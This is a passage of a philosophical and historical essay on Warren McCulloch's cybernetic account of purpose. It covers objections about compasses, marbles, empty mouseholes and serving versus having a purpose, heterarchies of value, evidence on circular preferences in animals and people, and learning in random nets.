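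Taylor's more serious objection is that negative feedback is ordinary causation. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (von Glasersfeld, 1990) reports his argument that the effects of a feedback device's behavior become causes of its later behavior, and that describing those causes leaves nothing for purpose to explain. A compass needle swings back to north when pushed aside, so it is easy to see a goal in its movement even though it has none. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless object without bringing in human purposes.

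In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that there was "little, if anything, in our paper to which he does not emphatically object". They classed the needle's motion as passive, since its energy comes from outside, but they agreed that it was desirable to call the motion purposeful, with the resting position as its goal. Nahas notes that this changed their classification, which had allowed only active behavior to have a purpose. This was a large concession, because if a needle has a purpose, so do very many other things.

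They also gave an example of their own, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, in which a car follows a man along a road, clearly to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behavior if sensors and mechanical controls were steering it instead of a driver. Perhaps it would make none for predicting where the car will go next. The example is a good defense of studying behavior from outside, but it leaves open whether the driverless car wants anything.

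McCulloch agrees that ordinary causes are enough, and he says that physiological functions have ends only in a "mechanistic sense", so that objection doesn't count against him. The compass needle is a harder problem for him, because he defines a goal as a state to which a system returns. Bedau makes the same point in *Goal-directed systems and the good* with a marble in a bowl. The marble rolls back to the bottom whichever way it is pushed, yet nobody thinks it is trying to get there.

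Bedau examines several attempts to exclude such cases by adding conditions to the mechanism, most of them based on proposals by the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Requiring two independent forces to restore the state doesn't exclude a steel pendulum above a magnet, which has gravity and magnetism but is no more goal-directed than a plain pendulum. Requiring the system's own structure to produce the balance of forces, so that taking the system apart would destroy the balance, doesn't exclude the marble, since shattering the bowl would do the same. Making the causes more roundabout doesn't help either, since one can add any number of steps by hanging pendulums from balloons and from each other.

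McCulloch includes a condition that is not on Bedau's list. In his circuits, a signal travels round a path and sets off a response that has its own energy supply, as in a telegraph repeater. The marble has neither a signal nor such a supply. Von Glasersfeld draws a similar line between a compass and a feedback device. The external field alone determines where the compass needle settles, but a feedback device compares what it senses with an internal reference value. Changing that value, as someone does when resetting a thermostat, can change how the device responds to the same input. Von Glasersfeld finds the clearest version of this idea in a 1973 book by William Powers, for whom the goal is the reference value itself and so lies neither outside the device nor in the future. He also reads the reference value into the 1943 paper, but that paper refers to signals from the goal, and its method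 rules out looking for a value inside the device.

A star is a harder case than the marble. If its core contracts, the core heats up, nuclear fusion speeds up, and the extra pressure pushes the core out again. This negative feedback runs on the star's own store of energy, yet few people would say that the star has a goal. To exclude it, McCulloch needs Bigelow's point about information. The stretch reflex would still work if a wire replaced one of its nerves and carried the same message. In the star, heat and pressure act on the core directly and carry no separate message that something else could carry instead. McCulloch hints at this condition in the lecture when he compares nerve cells to repeaters, but the sentence "It was information that went around the circuit" comes from his 1948 paper with Pitts.

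### The empty mousehole

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a different difficulty in 1959. A cat may crouch at a mousehole to catch a mouse when the hole is empty. On the 1943 account, the goal is a relation between the cat and another object, and signals from the goal guide the cat. Here there is no other object, so nothing can send a signal, yet the cat's purpose seems to be the same as if a mouse were there.

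Rosenblueth and colleagues could reply that the goal is a kind of final condition and need not involve any particular mouse. That addresses the definition of a goal, but not the feedback. The waiting cat gets no signal of how far it is from success, because there is no such distance.

On McCulloch's account, the hunt starts in the cat's stomach, which is empty whether or not there is a mouse in the hole. The same kind of filter that guides the cat's jump can also determine where it waits. If it does, waiting at an empty hole is a failure like jumping at a mouse that turns aside.

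This explains the cat's behavior, but McCulloch would have to loosen his definition, because no feedback stops the hunt at an empty hole. He would have to say that a circuit has a goal if success *would* stop it, even if it never succeeds. He would also need more than the stomach to explain why the cat hunts a mouse in particular, since a bowl of cream would fill the stomach just as well.

People can also look for things that have never existed, so a filter has no past successes to use. Von Glasersfeld answers that a goal is a representation the searcher constructs from earlier experience. A prisoner planning an escape, for example, has some picture of life outside and chooses actions that have worked before. The first half of the lecture offers a way to build such a picture, because a net can embody an idea even when nothing that fits it is present. If recognizing the pattern also stopped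 the search, the net would have a goal even if nothing in the world satisfied it.

McCulloch comes close to saying this when he compares a question to the cat's hunt. The question drives the search, and finding the answer ends it. In 1948 he and Pitts described a search that cannot end. A hungry man may find food, they wrote, but science can't hope for feedback that would supply a complete and true account of how the world works. The empty mousehole is therefore a stronger objection to the 1943 paper than to McCulloch's view, provided that he makes goals depend on forms as well as on circuits.

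### Serving a purpose and having one

In 1953 the philosopher Hans Jonas objected that serving a purpose is different from having one. A torpedo serves the purpose of the people who launched it. Its steering may be as good as a hunting animal's, but that shows only that it serves them well. The car that chases a man also seems to serve someone else's purpose, since a court would want to know who had set its controls.

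Nahas develops this line of criticism, which he also finds in the French philosophers Georges Canguilhem and Gilbert Simondon. Philosophers have long distinguished extrinsic purpose, which a knife gets from its maker or user, from the intrinsic purpose of a living thing. Nahas argues that extrinsic purpose depends on someone else already having a purpose. If so, comparing animals with torpedoes and thermostats can't explain the purposes of animals, because the comparison already assumes an agent with purposes. He thinks that a goal needs an agent who is both its source and its beneficiary, and that cybernetics left that agent out.

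This counts against McCulloch's definition. He uses a thermostat to explain how a reflex can seek different states, and his definition of a goal as a restored state doesn't distinguish the two. He calls us "a bundle of circular systems seeking various ends" but doesn't say what makes the ends ours. If a reflex came to hold the blood pressure at a level that was slowly killing the animal, that level would be its goal by this definition, just as a healthy level would be.

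The chess-playing machines McCulloch imagined in 1952 show the problem most clearly. Each has a feedback circuit that makes it want to play, so it calls out for an opponent, and once it is playing it tries to win. The most interesting machines start without the rules. They learn them by trial, because opponents stop playing whenever a machine breaks one, and if an opponent cheats consistently, they learn the cheating too. McCulloch calls these machines "ethical" and says they are free, unlike "moral" machines, which have the rules programmed in, and "virtuous" ones, whose wiring makes breaking the rules impossible.

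A critic like Jonas would say that these machines are free only with respect to the rules, because their builder gave them the desire to play. This objection isn't decisive by itself, because nobody chooses hunger either. If a goal that comes from outside is never one's own, then the cat doesn't have the goal of eating. McCulloch thinks we inherit the appetites we need to survive, and in the same essay he suggests that human beings are themselves the product of a long evolution of robots.

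A better test is whether the behavior benefits something. Bedau argues that the marble fails this test because its return to the bottom of the bowl benefits nothing. If an animal had a marble in a bowl as an organ of balance, the marble would roll exactly as before, but its return to the bottom would be good for the animal and would form part of a goal-directed system. Bedau thinks that even a plant has interests in this sense, because water makes it better off whether or not anyone cares about the plant. He needs to know what is good for something before he will say that it has an end. McCulloch and Pitts had instead used the end to determine what is good in 1948, when they said of the developing egg, "Everything suitable to that end is good."

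The cat's hunger meets this test because a cat that never eats will starve. The chess machine loses nothing by never finding an opponent, unless frustrating its desire to play is itself bad for it, and McCulloch gives no reason to think so. He could add the test to his account without changing any of his circuits, but he would then need to say what makes something good for an animal, and he can't derive that from a closed circuit alone.

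## Choosing between goals and forming new ideas

An animal has to choose between goals because its goal-seeking circuits share nerve cells and muscles, and because some acts can't go together. McCulloch's example is swallowing and breathing in, which would kill us if we did both at once. He says inhibitory links between circuits prevent this, so when something excites two conflicting circuits, only one of them works.

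F. H. Pike of Columbia University doubted this in the printed discussion of McCulloch and Pitts's 1948 paper. He said that swallowing and breathing each start from their own kind of stimulus, and that he saw no immediate need to assume that one must inhibit the other. He also complained that physiologists used "inhibition" as a name for a process they didn't understand. But he agreed that the two acts use some of the same muscles, which is why they could conflict.

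A goal that loses to a more urgent one may persist. McCulloch and Pitts say we have to do the more urgent thing now and the other when we can. Until then the unmet need stays active and grows more urgent, and it may break out at a bad moment. They regard this as a disease of the interaction between circuits, since each circuit may be working properly.

### Hierarchy and heterarchy

Suppose that circuits A, B and C each produce an act, and that an animal can do only one of these acts at a time. A inhibits B, and B inhibits C. If A also inhibits C, the result is a hierarchy with A at the top. If C inhibits A instead, the order is circular, and McCulloch calls this a heterarchy. In his 1952 essay on ethical robots, he sees no reason to expect either arrangement to be better for survival. Arbib writes in *A Note on a Heterarchy of Values* that the dictionary meaning of "heterarchy" is the rule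 of an alien, but that McCulloch's sense became established in cybernetics.

In *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets*, McCulloch (1945) gives a circular net of only six nerve cells. He draws circuits as closed loops, one inside another, with inhibitory links between them. He says a hierarchy can be drawn on a flat page without any lines crossing, but the circular net needs one crossing. The circular net needs no crossing on a torus, the surface of a ring, because the loops can go round the tube like bracelets and the link from the last loop to the first can continue round the ring.

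However, the crossing comes from putting the loops inside one another. If the loops are placed at the corners of a triangle, three links can join them in a circle on a flat page without crossing anything. The topology therefore adds little to the argument, which depends only on the circle.

McCulloch describes choices between two ends at a time. When all three circuits are excited, a circular net, in which A inhibits B, B inhibits C, and C inhibits A, may be unable to settle. If A stays active, B is silent, so nothing stops C, and C then silences A. The same happens if we start with B or C. McCulloch allows dominance to depend on how active each circuit is, so unequal activity could break the deadlock. But he introduced inhibition to ensure that one act wins, and a circle of absolute inhibition doesn't guarantee that.

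He also describes a circular net with no inhibition. Act A requires its own stimulus and B's, act B requires its own and C's, and act C requires its own and A's. Any two stimuli together produce exactly one act, so A is again chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. The drawback is that a stimulus presented alone produces no act.

### From circular preference to values

A scale of value gives each thing a number. An animal that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A can't be choosing by such a scale, because A's number would have to be both higher and lower than C's. In the 1945 paper McCulloch says that one such case, under constant conditions, is enough to show that values are not magnitudes of one kind. He thinks it shows "consistency of a higher order" in the animal, because the wiring of its nervous net accounts for all three choices.

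In the lecture, McCulloch calls any common measure of all values "a vain superstition". He traces the idea back to traders who weighed goods against precious metal. Plato wanted a similar measure for things that nobody sells, and psychologists later tried to work out how much sexual pleasure equals escape from a given pain.

He also argues that many ends are different kinds of quantity, as blood pressure and muscle length are. This argument is weaker, because things that differ in kind can still be ranked on one scale of preference, just as people put prices on both bread and haircuts. His case therefore depends on the circular preferences.

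Even if an animal's preferences really are circular, they only show what it chooses, and it could be choosing badly. McCulloch said in 1952 that questions of good and evil lie outside science, and that scientists can only study how organisms and machines evaluate things. That is a safer conclusion than the lecture's, because circular preferences show that no scale explains the animal's choices, but can't show that the things chosen have no comparable worth.

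### The rectangles and the rats

McCulloch had come across circular preferences in his own experiments on aesthetics in the 1920s. He took three rectangles, one divided into 2 equal smaller rectangles, one into 3 and one into 5, and had people compare them two at a time. He reports that the preferences were circular, but not how many people took part or how often they repeated their choices, so we can't rule out chance.

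The rat experiment would be better evidence. McCulloch and Pitts describe depriving rats of both food and sex until half choose one and half the other. If the two had a common measure, the rats should accept equal punishment to get either, but they accept far more for sex. Rats can also be so hungry that almost all prefer food to sex, sex to avoiding pain, and avoiding pain to food. In McCulloch's 1952 version, all of "say, a hundred male rats" choose this way, and the pain is an electric shock. He cites no study in either paper, and the experiment remains unidentified.

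Warden's *Animal Motivation* (1931) describes research of this kind. It says that Moss compared rats' drives for food and sex in 1924 by letting them choose, and that Tsai improved the technique the next year. Moss also used electric grills as an obstacle. Warden's own group at Columbia preferred to test one drive at a time by putting a standard obstacle between the rat and what it wanted. Warden distrusted choice tests because hunger and sexual arousal can affect each other, and because nobody knew how much starvation was equivalent to a given amount of sexual deprivation.

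Warden's objection is a problem for McCulloch's circle of preferences. Testing food against sex requires both incentives, but testing either against shock requires only one of them. Even if the experimenter starves the rats equally for every test, they may be in a different state in each, and there may be no single state in which their preferences are circular.

### Noise, changing needs and real circles

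A group can have circular preferences even when none of its members does. McCulloch gives an example in the 1952 essay. Three people sit in a circle, and each ranks himself first, the neighbor on his right second, and the neighbor on his left third. Each person's ranking is orderly, but the winner of an election between two of them depends on which two are nominated. In *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), 31 people chose between pairs of snacks, and the group's choices among Fruit Snacks, M&M's and Reese's were circular. Differences between people were enough to explain all such circular choices in the data.

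This explanation doesn't fit McCulloch's rats, if he described them correctly. A ranking of three things can agree with at most two of the three steps in a circle. If every rat had an orderly ranking, the percentages of rats that take each of the three steps would add up to at most 200, but for McCulloch's rats they add up to about 300.

The same limit applies to one person who chooses many times. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a student who offers an adviser two meeting places at a time. The adviser picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. The adviser teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer place, so the choices are reasonable even though they look irrational. The percentages add up to exactly 200. A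 second adviser makes the first two choices 90% of the time and the last only 30%. These percentages add up to 210, so no mixture of orderly rankings can produce them, even though the choices look more orderly than the first adviser's.

This matters for the best-known experiment on circular preference, which the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. From 18 volunteers, Tversky selected eight who seemed to choose in circles. Each compared every pair of five gambles 20 times. He treated the option a person chose more often as the preferred one, and concluded that some of the eight had circular preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues found that only one of the eight broke the limit by more than chance could explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 people they had not screened for this tendency, and added two more sets of gambles. Again only one person clearly broke the limit,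 in two of the three sets.

So most of these people could have had orderly preferences that changed from one moment to the next, but the test can't prove that they did. Someone who switched between two opposite circular preferences would choose each option in a pair half the time and pass easily. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of circular preferences might also fit the data.

Animals' needs change during experiments. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004), starlings seemed irrational because adding a poor option changed their choices among the others. But animals have to learn about options by experiencing them, and that experience can change their bodily state. The starlings' choices weren't circular, but a similar change in state could produce circular choices. *Hunger enhances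 consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports that monkeys chose more consistently when hungry, and that one monkey, Ada, made circular choices among foods when sated. Practice may also make choices more consistent. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), the share of people who made at least one circular choice between lotteries fell from 25% to 12% during the experiment.

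The best evidence that some human circles are real comes from how long people take to choose. People are slower and make more mistakes when two options seem nearly equal, so if a circle came from mistakes, at least one of its choices should usually be slow. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) reanalyzed two earlier experiments. In a rough first count, every choice was fast in 54% of the circles in one experiment and 90% in the other. They then used a stricter method that also allows for changing preferences, and still found a substantial number of circles.

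In the typical circle in their data, a person accepts several small trades but rejects their combined result. With gambles like Tversky's, someone might repeatedly give up a little of the prize for a slightly better chance of winning, yet still prefer the first gamble, with its large prize and poor chance, to the last. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries to encourage circles and found that a circle could be the most common pattern. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that Birnbaum has explained those results as a combination of changing preferences and errors, but their own method is meant to exclude that explanation.

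The 302-neuron nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* is closer to McCulloch's small net. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) put worms between pairs of attractive odors. At certain doses, the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group could show this cycle even if each worm had a fixed ranking, as long as the rankings differed between worms. The experimenters therefore retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl, and these now preferred diacetyl, as the majority had.

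A background of diacetyl weakened the worms' attraction to trimethylthiazole, and at moderate levels turned it into repulsion. A background of trimethylthiazole had no such effect on their attraction to diacetyl. Recordings linked this difference to particular sensory neurons, so an odor's value seems to change with the other odor present before any competition between whole circuits. This mechanism is not McCulloch's circle of inhibition, but the results still support his general point, because no fixed number for each odor can explain the choices.

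But such circles are rare even in worms. Iwanir and colleagues could confidently classify 243 sets of three different substances, and 3% were fully circular. In more than 85% of pairs, the worms preferred whichever option attracted them more strongly on its own. Rivalan, Winter and Nachev (2017), in *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice*, found that mice chose consistently between water rewards that differed only in size or only in probability. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* suggests that circles may arise when one test mixes different motivations. That explanation would fit McCulloch's example of rats better than his example of rectangles.

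McCulloch is probably right that some preferences are circular and that the circle can come from the nervous system itself. One stable circular preference is enough to rule out a scale that explains every choice. A scale could still be useful, though, because it could predict most choices. The evidence doesn't support his claim that dominance among necessary ends is "frequently circular".

### Random nets

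McCulloch drew the circular net himself, as he had drawn his nets for ideas, but he thinks it is too much to suppose that the ten billion neurons in a brain are connected according to a complete set of plans. McCulloch and Pitts add that the chromosomes probably contain too few particles to specify which cell connects to which.

A rough calculation supports them. Picking one cell out of ten billion takes about 33 yes-or-no choices, or bits, so listing just one connection for each cell would take about 330 billion bits. The human genome's roughly three billion letters can hold only about six billion bits. But a short instruction in the genes, such as "connect each cell to its neighbor," could settle billions of connections without a list. The calculation therefore rules out an arbitrary plan for every connection, but not detailed wiring that follows from rules.

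McCulloch thinks we inherit the general arrangement of our tissues, the reflexes and appetites we need to survive, and a few fixed ideas such as the qualities of sensation, position and motion. Everything else has to start from a random net. The connections in such a net can still have a pattern. For example, the chance that two cells connect might depend only on the distance between them, or also on direction and position.

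McCulloch expected large random nets to be easier to understand than small, carefully specified ones, as physicists find a gas easier to handle than a few interacting bodies. Pitts did most of this work. To estimate how often a cell fires, he assumed that its inputs fire independently at the same rate, and looked for the rate at which the cell would fire as often as each input. Suppose a cell has three inputs and fires when at least two fire together. If each input fires with probability f, the cell fires with probability 3f² − 2f³. This equals f when f is 0, 1/2 or 1, so even this simple net has three solutions, although McCulloch refers in the lecture to "the one and only frequency" that satisfies the condition.

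McCulloch and Pitts planned to give cortical tissue small electric shocks at one point and record the impulses at others. This would reveal some statistics of the wiring, but infinitely many kinds of net would still fit the results.

### What comes after 1, 2, 3?

The same problem arises when anyone infers an idea from behavior. Heinrich Klüver studied monkeys without a visual cortex. They could pick the larger of two equally bright spots and the brighter of two equally large ones, but they could not tell a small bright spot from a large dim one if both gave off the same total light. This suggested that total light was the only visual idea these monkeys had. Further experiments supported this, but McCulloch points out that the monkeys might later make some new discrimination.

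His other example is the series 1, 2, 3. If a man continues it with 4, he may have the whole numbers in mind. If he says 5, he may be thinking of the primes (McCulloch counts 1 as a prime), and 7 would fit that guess. But if he says 8 after 5, he may be adding the last two numbers each time. More answers can rule out some of the possible rules, but no finite number of answers can prove which rule he is following.

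The first three terms of a series do not determine the fourth. Take the formula n + k(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3), where n is the position in the series and k is any number. The first three terms are always 1, 2, 3, because one of the brackets is zero each time. The fourth is 4 + 6k, so we can make it any number by choosing k. It is 4 if k is 0, 5 if k is 1/6, and 10 if k is 1. We still need to explain how a nervous system settles on one rule.

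### Learning like a magnet

McCulloch looks for an answer in the physics of magnetizing a steel bar. The bar begins with many little magnets pointing in random directions. An outside force turns them, neighboring magnets affect one another, and when the force stops they stay where they are. He matches this with a random net that learns:

| Steel bar | Nervous net |
|---|---|
| Unmagnetized bar | Random net |
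| Applied magnetic force | Excitation |
| Influence of neighboring magnets | Changes in structure when nearby cells are active together |
| Magnetization | Formation of connections |
| Permanent magnetism | Connections last used on the way to a goal |

The last row connects learning with purpose. An animal facing a new problem may act at random until something works, and then tends to repeat what worked. McCulloch's rule that joint activity strengthens a connection doesn't explain this by itself, because unsuccessful attempts use connections too. McCulloch and Pitts propose that success ends the activity, and that the cells keep growing along the pattern they used last. If so, no separate part of the brain has to signal satisfaction. They admit they can't prove this proposal. Another difficulty is that activity can also end when an animal gives up, and the same process should then preserve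 the last failure.

Learning also makes the mathematics harder. At first, a theorist may be able to describe a random net by how cells relate in pairs or threes. As the net becomes ordered, McCulloch says, the description has to include relations among ever larger groups. He compares this to water freezing, and says the mathematics for describing it is as weak as any in physics.

His greater worry is that solving all this would not be enough. A net that learns the way steel becomes magnetized might give 4 after 1, 2, 3 without having the idea of the whole numbers. Many rules give the same next number, so the right answer doesn't show which rule the net has, or whether it has one. McCulloch thinks that to have the rule, a net must also be able to state it in signs.

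McCulloch looks for the remedy in closed circuits because they let a finite net repeat an operation as often as needed. A circuit that adds one to its last result and feeds the new result back will produce 4, 5, 6 and so on. Another could add the last two results. These examples are not McCulloch's, but they show how a loop can contain a rule as well as its next result. They don't show how a random net would form the right loop or express the rule in signs. McCulloch says only that we may be able to picture this if learning can produce such circuits.

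Others later developed the comparison with magnets. In 1954 B. G. Cragg and H. N. V. Temperley compared the cooperative behavior of neurons with that of atoms in a magnet. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a net of on-off cells in which any two cells affect each other equally. As the cells change one at a time, a quantity like a magnet's energy never increases, so the net settles. If the connections store a pattern, the net can often recover all of it from a part. McCulloch gave a similar example, in which someone completes a square with a missing corner. The resemblance isn't evidence that Cragg, Temperley or Hopfield got the idea from his lecture. Filling in a stored pattern also falls short of stating a law.

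McCulloch doesn't expect to find one rule of induction in every brain. Two animals may reach the same conclusion by different rules, just as the whole numbers and the primes both begin 1, 2, 3 (he counts 1 as a prime). He also thinks experience changes the rules themselves, so people born alike would come to reason differently. Neurons either fire or don't, but he doesn't think this makes two-valued logic the only proper logic, since people with such neurons have invented logics with three values and with infinitely many.

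McCulloch ends by saying that the good behavior of his blocks depended on a superstition called causality. He doesn't explain this, but it follows naturally from the problem of induction. We infer that a block fell because another struck it, but no finite number of falling blocks can prove that the next will behave the same way. He had called a common measure of value a vain superstition, but he says causality is "not yet quite vain", which presumably means that it still works well enough to use.
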